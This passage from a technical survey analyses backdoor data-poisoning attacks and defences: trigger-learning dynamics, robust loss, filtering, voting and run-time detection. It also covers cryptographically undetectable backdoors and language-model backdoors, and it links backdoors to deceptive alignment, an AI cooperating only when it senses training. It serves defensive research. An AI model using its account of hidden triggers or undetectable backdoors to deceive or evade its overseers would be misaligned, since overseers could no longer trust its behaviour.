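Manoj and Blum's attack theorem requires a perfect fit to the training data and a poisoned sample large enough for the backdoor to work on new marked inputs. The second requirement is a problem for neural networks because, as Manoj and Blum concede, uniform convergence and VC arguments don't explain how well networks do on new data.

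A network that can fit random labels on its whole training set can also perfectly fit a few hundred false labels that all follow the same rule. Its memorisation capacity is therefore likely to be large, except where ordinary data cover every possible input, so capacity can't help anyone choose between two architectures or training methods.

The theory can rule out a network that memorises each poisoned image separately and still labels new marked images correctly only if there are more poisoned examples than the network has parameters. No real attack uses that many. A learner that can choose any function on ten-bit strings could memorise in this way, but neural networks evidently don't, since they learn triggers from a small number of examples. The explanation must lie in which network training finds among the many that fit the data.

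### Learning the trigger before the real features

*A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks*, a 2024 paper by Boqi Li and Weiwei Liu, analyses the training process directly. In their model, an image is a row of patches. One patch contains one of K possible features, whose sign gives the label, and the others contain noise. The attacker overwrites a noise patch with the trigger v and changes the label. A two-layer convolutional network learns from these images by gradient descent, with the second layer's weights fixed.

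The network responds to the trigger and to the features through the same filters. Let g be a filter's response to the trigger, n the size of the training set and m the number of poisoned examples. Early in training, and leaving out constants, g grows at the rate

g′ = (m/n) · ‖v‖² · g².

The factor m/n is the fraction of images with the trigger, and g² comes from the cubic shape of the activation function near zero. The response starts at about σ₀‖v‖, where σ₀ is the scale of the random initial weights, and reaches 1 after about time n/(m‖v‖³σ₀). A feature of length 1 appears in 1/K of the images, so the same calculation gives a time of about K/σ₀ for the feature. The network therefore learns the trigger first if m‖v‖³ is larger than n/K.

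For example, in a set of 10,000 images with 100 different features, each feature appears about 100 times. If the attacker submits 50 images with a trigger twice as strong as a feature, the network learns the trigger four times as fast, although it appears half as often. Li and Liu prove that if m‖v‖² is much larger than n/K, the trained network has high accuracy on clean images and gives nearly all images with the trigger the attacker's label. A network trained on clean data is unaffected by the trigger.

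Taken literally, the proof's assumptions would require more than four million dimensions per patch for 2,000 training images, while a whole MNIST image has 784 pixels. The condition on m also requires m to grow in proportion to n when the number of features and the trigger are fixed. By contrast, Manoj and Blum's theorem needs only a constant number of poisoned examples, as the language-model experiments also found. The condition is only sufficient, so attacks with fewer poisoned examples might also succeed.

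Li and Liu's own experiments suggest that they do. They trained networks on 2,000 to 10,000 MNIST images and poisoned between 1% and 10% of them. They reported the results by share, but the pattern is clearer by number. A dash marks a combination that they didn't test:

| Poisoned images | 2,000 in total | 4,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.8% | 1.0% | – | 7.0% | – |
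| 120 | 1.1% | 85.8% | 84.3% | – | – |
| 160 | 3.0% | 96.3% | – | 98.9% | – |
| 200 | 69.0% | 99.2% | – | – | 99.3% |

The percentages are attack success rates. For training sets of 4,000 images or more, roughly 120 to 160 poisoned images are enough for the attack to work, regardless of the set's size. The smallest training set is the hardest to poison, even though the same number of poisoned images makes up a larger share of it. This may be because Li and Liu kept the other training settings fixed, so a network with fewer images may have gone through fewer updates.

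This work studies which patterns the network learns first rather than which functions it could represent, so it doesn't use the notion of excess capacity. But its proof keeps one of Manoj and Blum's conditions in another form, by assuming that the trigger is perpendicular to every real feature.

### Changing the complexity of the learner

If spare flexibility causes backdoors, a less flexible learner should resist them. *Backdoor Learning Curves*, by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, tested this in 2021 by giving the poisoned examples a weight β that rises from 0 to 1. At each β, the learner minimises

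loss on clean data + β · loss on poisoned data + λ · size of the weights.

The backdoor learning curve shows how the loss on marked test inputs, with the attacker's label counted as correct, changes with β. If the curve falls quickly, the learner picks up the backdoor easily. To compare learners, Cinà and colleagues used the slope of the curve at β = 0, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1.

A small calculation shows the effect of λ. Suppose a marked negative has a score of −1 without its trigger, the trigger has length 1 in an unused direction, and the learner chooses the weight w on that direction by minimising

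½β(1 − (−1 + w))² + ½λw².

The best choice is w = 2β/(β + λ), and the marked input changes sides when w exceeds 1, which happens when β exceeds λ. With λ = 0.1, the backdoor works once β exceeds 0.1, but with λ = 2 it never works, even when the poisoned examples count fully. The penalty also shrinks the weight on the real signal, but ordinary inputs stay on the same side of the boundary, so a learner can resist the backdoor and still be accurate on clean data.

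Cinà and colleagues found such settings in practice. They trained several kinds of linear classifier and a non-linear support vector machine on pairs of classes from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, with 1,500 training images per pair. They tried 10 penalty strengths for the linear classifiers and 50 combinations of settings for the non-linear one. Some of these settings gave high clean accuracy and an ineffective backdoor. They argue that a model needs a more complex decision function to learn the backdoor as well as the real task, and that a strong enough penalty prevents this. More poison and larger triggers made the backdoor easier to learn. They also fine-tuned two sizes of ResNet for 10 or 50 epochs, treating longer training as another source of complexity.

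The slope at β = 0 can mislead as a measure of vulnerability, and the whole curve is more reliable. In the small calculation, λ = 2 gives a rescaled slope of about 0.7, which suggests a learner that is easy to poison, but the backdoor never works.

These experiments support the idea that backdoors need spare flexibility, but this is flexibility of the learner, not of the hypothesis class, so memorisation capacity doesn't measure it. Cinà and colleagues varied something closer to Arpit and colleagues' effective capacity, which counts only the classifiers that training can reach.

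### A detector that only the poison switches on

Flexibility can also help the attacker when the clean task makes no use of it. In September 2026, Seddik and Seddik compared a linear model with a model that has one extra, curved unit:

f(x) = ⟨w, x⟩ + (κ/2)·⟨u, x⟩² + c.

The data come from two Gaussian classes. The attacker adds a trigger of strength α to a share π of the examples in one class and changes their labels. Both models minimise squared loss with unlimited data. Seddik and Seddik fix the direction u to point towards the trigger, adjusted for the data's covariance. This is a simplified version of feature learning, in which a network adapts its internal features to the data.

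On clean data, the best value of the curvature κ is exactly zero, so the extra unit does nothing. Poisoning makes κ nonzero, and the unit then detects the trigger. In the linear model, the poison adds a weight proportional to πα along the trigger. Marking a test input moves it by α in that direction, so its score shifts in proportion to πα². In the model with the extra unit, κ is proportional to πα² and the unit responds to the square of the trigger's strength, so the shift is proportional to πα⁴. To keep the shift constant as π falls, the attacker has to increase α in proportion to π^(−1/2) against the linear model, but only π^(−1/4) against the other.

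Suppose the classes are far enough apart for 93% clean accuracy, the trigger is unrelated to the difference between them, and the attacker poisons one in 10,000 of the class's examples and wants a 90% success rate. Under their formulas, the trigger must be about 250 standard deviations long against the linear model and about 19 against the other. The loss of clean accuracy is proportional to π² for both models, which makes it too small to notice.

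Both models have zero memorisation capacity on these data. Gaussian inputs can fall anywhere, so any classifier with a backdoor mislabels some of them. The classes also overlap, so no classifier is always right, which violates Manoj and Blum's assumption of realisability. The two problems are equally safe by the formal measure, but one needs a trigger 13 times as long as the other. The informal idea of spare capacity describes this difference well, because the backdoor uses a unit that the clean task leaves idle. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg looked for such idle neurons when they pruned backdoored networks in 2018.

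It is less certain that trained networks use the same mechanism. When Seddik and Seddik used gradient descent to choose u as well, the resulting direction was between 64% and 95% aligned with the trigger, and less aligned when the trigger was stronger. They also trained a network with its features either frozen or free to adapt. On synthetic data, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, the adaptive version could be backdoored with a weaker trigger at every proportion of poisoned data tested.

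The main comparison on MNIST is harder to interpret. With 1% poison and a trigger of strength 1, the attack succeeded 97% of the time against the model with the extra unit and 15% of the time against the linear one. Both models were trained on samples from Gaussian distributions fitted to the images, not on the images themselves. Their clean accuracies also differed, at 97% and 85%, although the theory predicts that they should be almost equal. Some of the gap in attack success may therefore have a cause other than the detector.

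In Seddik and Seddik's formula, the required trigger strength is inversely proportional to √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), where v is the trigger's direction and Σ is the covariance of the data. This quantity is largest where the data vary least, so by this formula low-variance directions are best for the attacker, as Wang and colleagues and Flynn and colleagues also conclude. Yet Seddik and Seddik write that a trigger can be weaker in a direction where the data vary a lot. In their image experiments, they placed the trigger in the direction of largest variance, where their formula requires the strongest trigger.

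## What a defender can detect or remove

Measuring ordinary error doesn't reveal a backdoor. Manoj and Blum propose that the learner instead check, during training, how a classifier behaves on patched inputs. Other defences check each new input for the trigger at run time.

### Robust loss

The *robust loss* of a classifier is the share of examples that some allowed patch would cause it to mislabel. For a classifier h and a set S of labelled examples,

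robust loss(h, S) = share of (x, y) in S with h(patch(x)) ≠ y for at least one allowed patch.

The robust loss is never smaller than the ordinary error, since one allowed patch changes nothing.

In the three-dimensional example, suppose the allowed patches add (0, 0, s) for any s between −1 and 1. They never change x₁, whose sign is the true label, so the true weights (1, 0, 0) have a robust loss of 0 on ordinary data. With the backdoored weights (1, 0, 4), a patch can shift a score by up to 4 in either direction, but ordinary scores are at most 2 in absolute value. Every ordinary point therefore has a patch that flips its predicted label, and the robust loss is 1.

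The attacker submits the point (−1.5, 0.7, 1) with the label +1. An allowed patch can remove the trigger, which gives the ordinary negative (−1.5, 0.7, 0). A classifier that gets the poisoned example right under every patch must also label this ordinary point +1, so it gets ordinary negatives wrong. If there are fewer poisoned examples than ordinary negatives, the learner does best to misclassify the poisoned ones. With enough clean data, the smallest possible robust loss is then about α, the poisoned share of the training set, although the smallest possible ordinary training error is still 0.

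### Either a robust classifier or an alarm

Manoj and Blum turn this into an algorithm for a chosen error level ε:

1. Find the classifier ĥ in H with the smallest robust loss on the training set.
2. If that loss is at most 2ε, use ĥ.
3. Otherwise, reject the training set as corrupted.

By Theorem 14, this defeats the attacker with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of clean examples is at least of order (V + log(1/δ))/ε², where V is the VC dimension of the *robust loss class*. For each classifier in H, this class has one function that marks the labelled examples that some patch would make the classifier get wrong.

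If the learner keeps ĥ, the robust loss of ĥ on the clean part of the training set is at most 2ε/(1 − α). By uniform convergence, its robust loss on new ordinary inputs is at most about ε higher. If no more than half of the training set is poisoned, the loss on new inputs is therefore at most 5ε, and this bound holds for every allowed patch, including the attacker's. If the learner rejects the training set, the alarm is justified because the true labeller has a robust loss of 0 on clean data.

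Manoj and Blum prove the second half by contradiction. Suppose ĥ has a robust loss of at most ε on ordinary inputs and also fits the poisoned examples.

- Inputs whose true label is not t make up at least 1/50 of ordinary data. Patches can therefore make ĥ mislabel at most a share 50ε of them.
- Because ĥ fits a large enough poisoned sample, the attacker's patch makes it mislabel at least a share 1 − ε_adv of the same inputs.

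Both can be true only if 50ε ≥ 1 − ε_adv. For ε_adv = 0.05, this is impossible whenever ε is below 0.019.

The published proof has a small error. It assumes that the robust loss on the training set is small, but then treats it as zero on the poisoned examples. If these make up less than 2ε of the training set, ĥ can disagree with the attacker's label on every one of them and still pass the test. The theorem still holds, because a classifier that rejects the attacker's labels hasn't learned the backdoor. Passing the test therefore shows that the classifier is safe, but the training set may still contain poisoned examples.

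The margin check that resists attacks on linear classifiers works on the same principle.

### What the learner has to know and compute

The learner has to know the allowed patches. If the list omits the attacker's patch, a low robust loss gives no guarantee against that patch. If the list is too broad, the test can flag clean data as poisoned. For instance, patches of length 1.5 along the first axis would push some clean points across the true boundary, so even the true labeller would have a positive robust loss.

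The robust loss class must also have finite VC dimension V. For linear classifiers in d dimensions, V is at most d + 1 if the triggers form a closed, convex set that is symmetric around zero, such as all triggers up to a given length. With d = 100, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 42,000 clean examples, times an unstated constant.

V can be infinite even when H has VC dimension 1. Suppose the ordinary inputs are the positive integers, and there is one extra point z_A for every finite set A of them. Each classifier labels a single extra point negative and everything else positive. Patches can move the integer i to any z_A whose set A contains i. The classifier that is negative at z_A then makes a robust error on exactly the integers in A. Any pattern of robust errors on any finite list of integers is therefore possible, so uniform convergence fails.

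Finally, the learner has to minimise the robust loss, which may be computationally intractable. Efficient algorithms exist for linear classifiers if the set of triggers is bounded. For neural networks, practitioners approximate the minimum by *adversarial training*. At each step they search for the small change to each training example that most increases the loss, then train the network on the changed examples.

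### A trial on handwritten digits

Manoj and Blum tried this on MNIST in 2021. The trigger was an "X" in the top left corner of the image, and the target label was 0. No pixel could change by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the learner knew this limit. They trained a small convolutional network for two passes through the data, once normally and once adversarially:

| Poisoned share of training set | 0% | 5% | 15% | 20% | 30% |
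|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor success, ordinary training | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Backdoor success, adversarial training | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 5% |
| Training error, ordinary training | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Training error, adversarial training | 2% | 7% | 17% | 22% | 33% |
| Training robust loss, adversarial training | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Test error, adversarial training | 2% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 6% |

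With 5% poison, the backdoor always worked after ordinary training and never after adversarial training. The adversarially trained networks' robust loss on the training data rose from 0.09 with no poison to 0.41 with 30% poison. In every column, this loss rose by about the poisoned share, as in the three-dimensional example, and so did ordinary training error. The adversarially trained networks apparently did not fit most of the false labels. Results were similar for the other nine target labels, with backdoor success between 3% and 6% at 30% poison.

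At 20% poison, a cautious learner would have rejected the training set because of its robust loss of 0.27, even though the backdoor had almost no effect on the classifier. At 5% poison, robust loss is an unreliable warning sign. A defender would find the loss of 0.13 suspicious only if they knew that clean data give 0.09, and Manoj and Blum estimated these values from 5,000 sampled images, with a margin of error of about 0.02. Robust loss cannot reveal poisoning in an ordinarily trained network, because it was 1.00 even on clean data.

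In this trial the learner trained against changes of exactly the size the attacker could use. Gao, Wu and colleagues tested several kinds of attack in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) and found that the protection depends on which changes the learner trains against. For example, training against spatial changes to the image gave notable protection against common patch triggers. They also propose a hybrid strategy to cover several kinds of attack.

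### Filtering and robust learning are nearly the same problem

Most defences try to delete the poisoned examples before training. Manoj and Blum found that, in a sense, a learner can't avoid this step. They compared two problems. In *backdoor filtering*, the defender deletes enough poisoned examples that minimising the robust loss on the rest produces a classifier with low robust loss on new inputs. In *robust generalisation*, the defender has to produce such a classifier by any method.

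Theorem 17 shows that when at most a third of the training set is poisoned, a filter is enough for robust generalisation if it keeps at least a fraction 1 − ε of the clean examples and leaves a set on which some classifier has robust loss of order ε. Deleting a fraction ε of the clean examples changes any classifier's robust loss on them by at most ε, so low robust loss on the filtered set still implies low robust loss on new inputs, even if a few poisoned examples remain.

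Theorem 18 goes the other way and builds a filter out of any robust learner:

1. Minimise the robust loss on the whole training set. If the result is already of order ε, delete nothing.
2. Otherwise, split the training set at random into two halves.
3. Run the robust learner on each half, which gives two classifiers.
4. Check each classifier on the half it did not train on, and mark every example whose given label it disagrees with.
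5. Delete the marked examples.

A robust classifier gives a poisoned example its true label, which differs from the attacker's label, so step 4 marks the example. The classifier also gives most clean examples their true labels, so step 4 leaves those unmarked. Cross-checking matters because a classifier's mistakes on its own training examples can be a poor guide to its accuracy on other examples.

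Suppose a training set has 60,000 examples, of which 6,000 are poisoned, and the robust learner has a 1% error rate on both clean and marked inputs. The filter deletes about 5,940 poisoned examples and 540 clean ones. The poisoned share falls from 10% to about 0.1%.

The equivalence is only nearly exact because the theorem loses a factor of 2. Filtering a training set with a poisoned share α requires a robust learner that tolerates a share of 2α, since one half of the set may by chance receive more than its share of the poison. Theorem 18 therefore allows a poisoned share of at most 1/6. Manoj and Blum call the factor a limitation of their analysis, and it is much larger than necessary for large training sets. In the example, each half receives 3,000 poisoned examples, give or take about 40, so a learner that tolerates slightly more than 10% would be enough.

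The two theorems concern the number of examples needed. The equivalence extends to computing time only if the learner can also minimise the robust loss efficiently. Manoj and Blum leave open which problems allow both efficient filtering and efficient adversarial training.

### Voting among classifiers

A learner that doesn't know the allowed patches can instead limit the influence of any small group of examples. In *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) consider an attacker who replaces up to a fraction η of the training examples with anything, to cause an error on one known test input. They prove that in the realisable setting, the lowest error a learner can guarantee is of order dη, where d is the VC dimension.

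Their learner splits n training examples into about 7ηn parts, trains a classifier on each part, and takes a majority vote. The attacker can replace only ηn examples, so at most a seventh of the parts contain any poison. The vote can be wrong only if at least 1/2 − 1/7 = 5/14 of the classifiers are trained on clean data and still err. Each part has about 1/(7η) examples, and a good learner has an average error of about 7dη from that many examples. By Markov's inequality, the probability that at least 5/14 of the classifiers err in this way is at most about 20dη.

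Smaller parts give less accurate classifiers, but larger parts mean fewer votes, so the attacker can corrupt a bigger share of the votes.

The vote also provides a certificate for each prediction. If 80 of 100 classifiers vote "spam", an attacker must change at least 30 votes to prevent a majority for "spam". Replacing any 29 training examples therefore cannot change the answer.

The guarantee is weaker without realisability. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) shows that the smallest achievable gap between a learner's error and that of the best classifier in H is then about √(dη), up to logarithmic factors, and that only a randomised learner can achieve it. For d = 10 and η = 0.0001, √(dη) is about 3%, while dη is 0.1%.

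Neither result directly covers a backdoor in Manoj and Blum's framework, because both bound the error on test inputs from the ordinary distribution, where marked inputs may have probability zero. In the three-dimensional example, a clean part of the data doesn't determine the third weight, so ERM trained on that part might still mislabel marked inputs. Voting helps if the learner also prefers small weights, because each clean part then gives a third weight of 0 and a classifier that labels marked inputs correctly. To win the vote, the attacker has to poison about half the parts, so a fixed number of poisoned examples is no longer enough if the number of parts grows with the training set.

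### Catching the trigger at run time

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, use the same voting idea against an attacker who can rewrite the classifier itself. They define a game in which the trigger is one complete input, x*, instead of a mark:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution D and an original classifier f in H.
2. Chance draws the trigger x* from D.
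3. The attacker chooses a backdoored classifier f* in H that disagrees with f on x*, but on at most a share ε of inputs from D.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either f with a new random input, or f* with x*, and has to tell which.

The defender can examine the classifier fully and draw more inputs from D. It wins half the time by guessing.

The defender could not win the game for some very simple classes if the attacker knew x* before choosing f. Suppose each classifier labels exactly one n-bit string positive, so the VC dimension is 1. The attacker could let f be positive only at x*, and f* only at some other random string. Replacing f with f* would then change the label at x* from positive to negative. Whether the defender received f with a random input or f* with x*, it would see a random classifier and an unrelated random input, so it could only guess.

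With a random trigger, Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best guaranteed probability of winning is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC(H) · ε)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor".

The defender receives a classifier f′ and an input x′, and predicts f(x′) without relying on f′(x′). It draws about 1/(5ε) inputs from D, labels them with f′, and uses a standard learning method to predict the label of x′. It repeats this many times with fresh inputs and takes a majority vote. If the result differs from f′(x′), the defender reports a backdoor.

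With m = 1/(5ε), the method's average error is at most d/m. The vote can fail in these ways:

- If f′ is the original f, more than half the predictions are wrong with probability at most 2d/m.
- If f′ is the backdoored f*, a batch includes an input on which f and f* disagree with probability at most 1/5. With enough repetitions, this almost never spoils as many as a quarter of the votes.
- The learning method itself can also err on x*. This spoils a quarter of the votes with probability at most 4d/m.

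Since the defender faces f and f* equally often, its overall failure probability is about 3d/m, or 15dε. For d = 100 and ε = 0.00001, the defender wins at least about 98.5% of the time. The argument works only for a random trigger because d/m is an average over inputs from D. An attacker who chose x* could pick an input on which the learning method usually fails.

No defender can do much better in general. The attacker can choose d inputs for which H contains every possible labelling, give d − 1 of them probability ε each, and pick f at random from the 2ᵈ labellings. If the trigger is one of these rare inputs, which happens with probability (d − 1)ε, the attacker flips its label. The result is another random labelling, so the defender can't recognise the change.

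### The VC dimension and the capacity measure different things

The attacker chooses D in this game, so the VC dimension describes the worst distribution for the defender. Memorisation capacity describes one given distribution.

The two measures can therefore give different results for the same class. The class of all functions on ten-bit strings has capacity 0 when every string is equally likely. But in the game, the attacker can flip the label of a single string, with ε = 1/1,024, and the defender can only guess, because it has the classifier but no true labels to compare it with.

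By contrast, halfspaces through the origin in three dimensions have a VC dimension of only 3, so the voting defender wins with probability at least about 1 − 45ε. But if ordinary data lie in a plane, the capacity is at least 1 and poisoning succeeds. The defender's guarantee applies only to random draws from D, which never produce the marked inputs because those lie outside the plane.

*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) studies a third setting, in which the distribution is fixed and the attacker can choose specific inputs, and shows that a defence exists for every task with bounded VC dimension. The fixed distribution makes defence easier than in Christiano and colleagues' game, but the attacker's choice of inputs makes it harder, so neither result implies the other.

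### Limits on computing time

The voting strategy takes exponential time with the learning method that gives the best bound. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient learning algorithm for H can replace that method, so if H can be learned efficiently, it can also be defended efficiently.

Defence can also be faster than learning. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. A uniformly random input reaches a given leaf after k checks with probability 2⁻ᵏ. If the trigger reaches its leaf after a checks in f and b checks in f*, the two trees disagree on at least a 2^−(a+b) fraction of inputs. A backdoor with ε = 2⁻⁴⁰ therefore requires a + b ≥ 40. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input needs 20 or more checks less than 0.1% of the time. The defender can report a backdoor whenever the input needs 20 or more checks.

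No efficient defence exists for general circuits of polynomial size under standard cryptographic assumptions. The attacker can scramble the circuit so that nobody can efficiently tell whether it has a special case for x*.

A defender who has no suspicious input to test may also be unable to detect a backdoor by examining the model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* describes a malicious trainer who hides a digital-signature check in a classifier. Someone who can only query the original and backdoored models, and doesn't have the secret key, can't feasibly find an input on which they differ. In another construction, the trainer tampers only with the random numbers used in training, and even full access to the weights and training data doesn't help a defender detect the backdoor. Adding random noise to inputs at run time can neutralise some backdoors, but the defender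 has to know how much the attacker can change an input.

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. Suppose the original function f reports whether certain bits of x contain an odd number of ones, and the backdoored model differs from f on a share ε of inputs. To compute f(x), the defender picks a random string r, flips the bits of x wherever r has a one, and queries the model on r and on the flipped string. The answers differ exactly when f(x) is "odd", unless the model differs from f on one of the two queries, which has probability at most 2ε. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) develops this approach for functions that are close to linear or polynomial. It also shows that such methods can't beat learning a clean function from scratch if they have to work for every distribution.

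Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system cooperates only when it sees signs that it is in training. They note that the analogy is imperfect because the trigger in deceptive alignment need not be random.

### Whether a defender can learn what the attacker taught the model

An attacker who can only poison data can't install a trigger-recognition rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* proves this by treating the attacker's training procedure as a learning algorithm. The procedure turns a labelled sample into a model, and running that model on a new input shows whether the input carries the trigger. A defender with as many labelled examples can therefore run the same procedure and learn the rule just as accurately.

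The proof applies only if the rule influences training solely through the labels and the training inputs follow the distribution on which the attacker later uses the backdoor. It doesn't cover edited weights or tampered random numbers, which the known cryptographic backdoors use.

The secret-key experiments also tested defenders, who fine-tuned the same language models as the attackers. With 10,000 trigger examples and a rule that depended on one secret position, the attackers' models separated triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' with 85% to 93%. With a completely random key, both were between 48% and 51%. The attackers' models were still 82% to 87% accurate on their training examples, so they had memorised many labels without learning the rule. For three published attacks, based on sentence structure, writing style and word statistics, the attackers' and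 defenders' accuracies differed by at most two percentage points.

The result assumes that the defender has inputs labelled by whether they trigger the backdoor. A defender who has only a poisoned training set doesn't know which examples are the attacker's, and finding them means solving the filtering problem.

A defender with full access to the model can try to generate labelled examples by searching for text that sets off the backdoor. The paper's experiments used Piccolo, an existing search method, on backdoors that fire only when k particular strings all appear in the input. For k up to 2, the resulting labels were as useful as the true ones. For k between 3 and 8, the defender typically needed about three times as many examples. At k = 10, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples.
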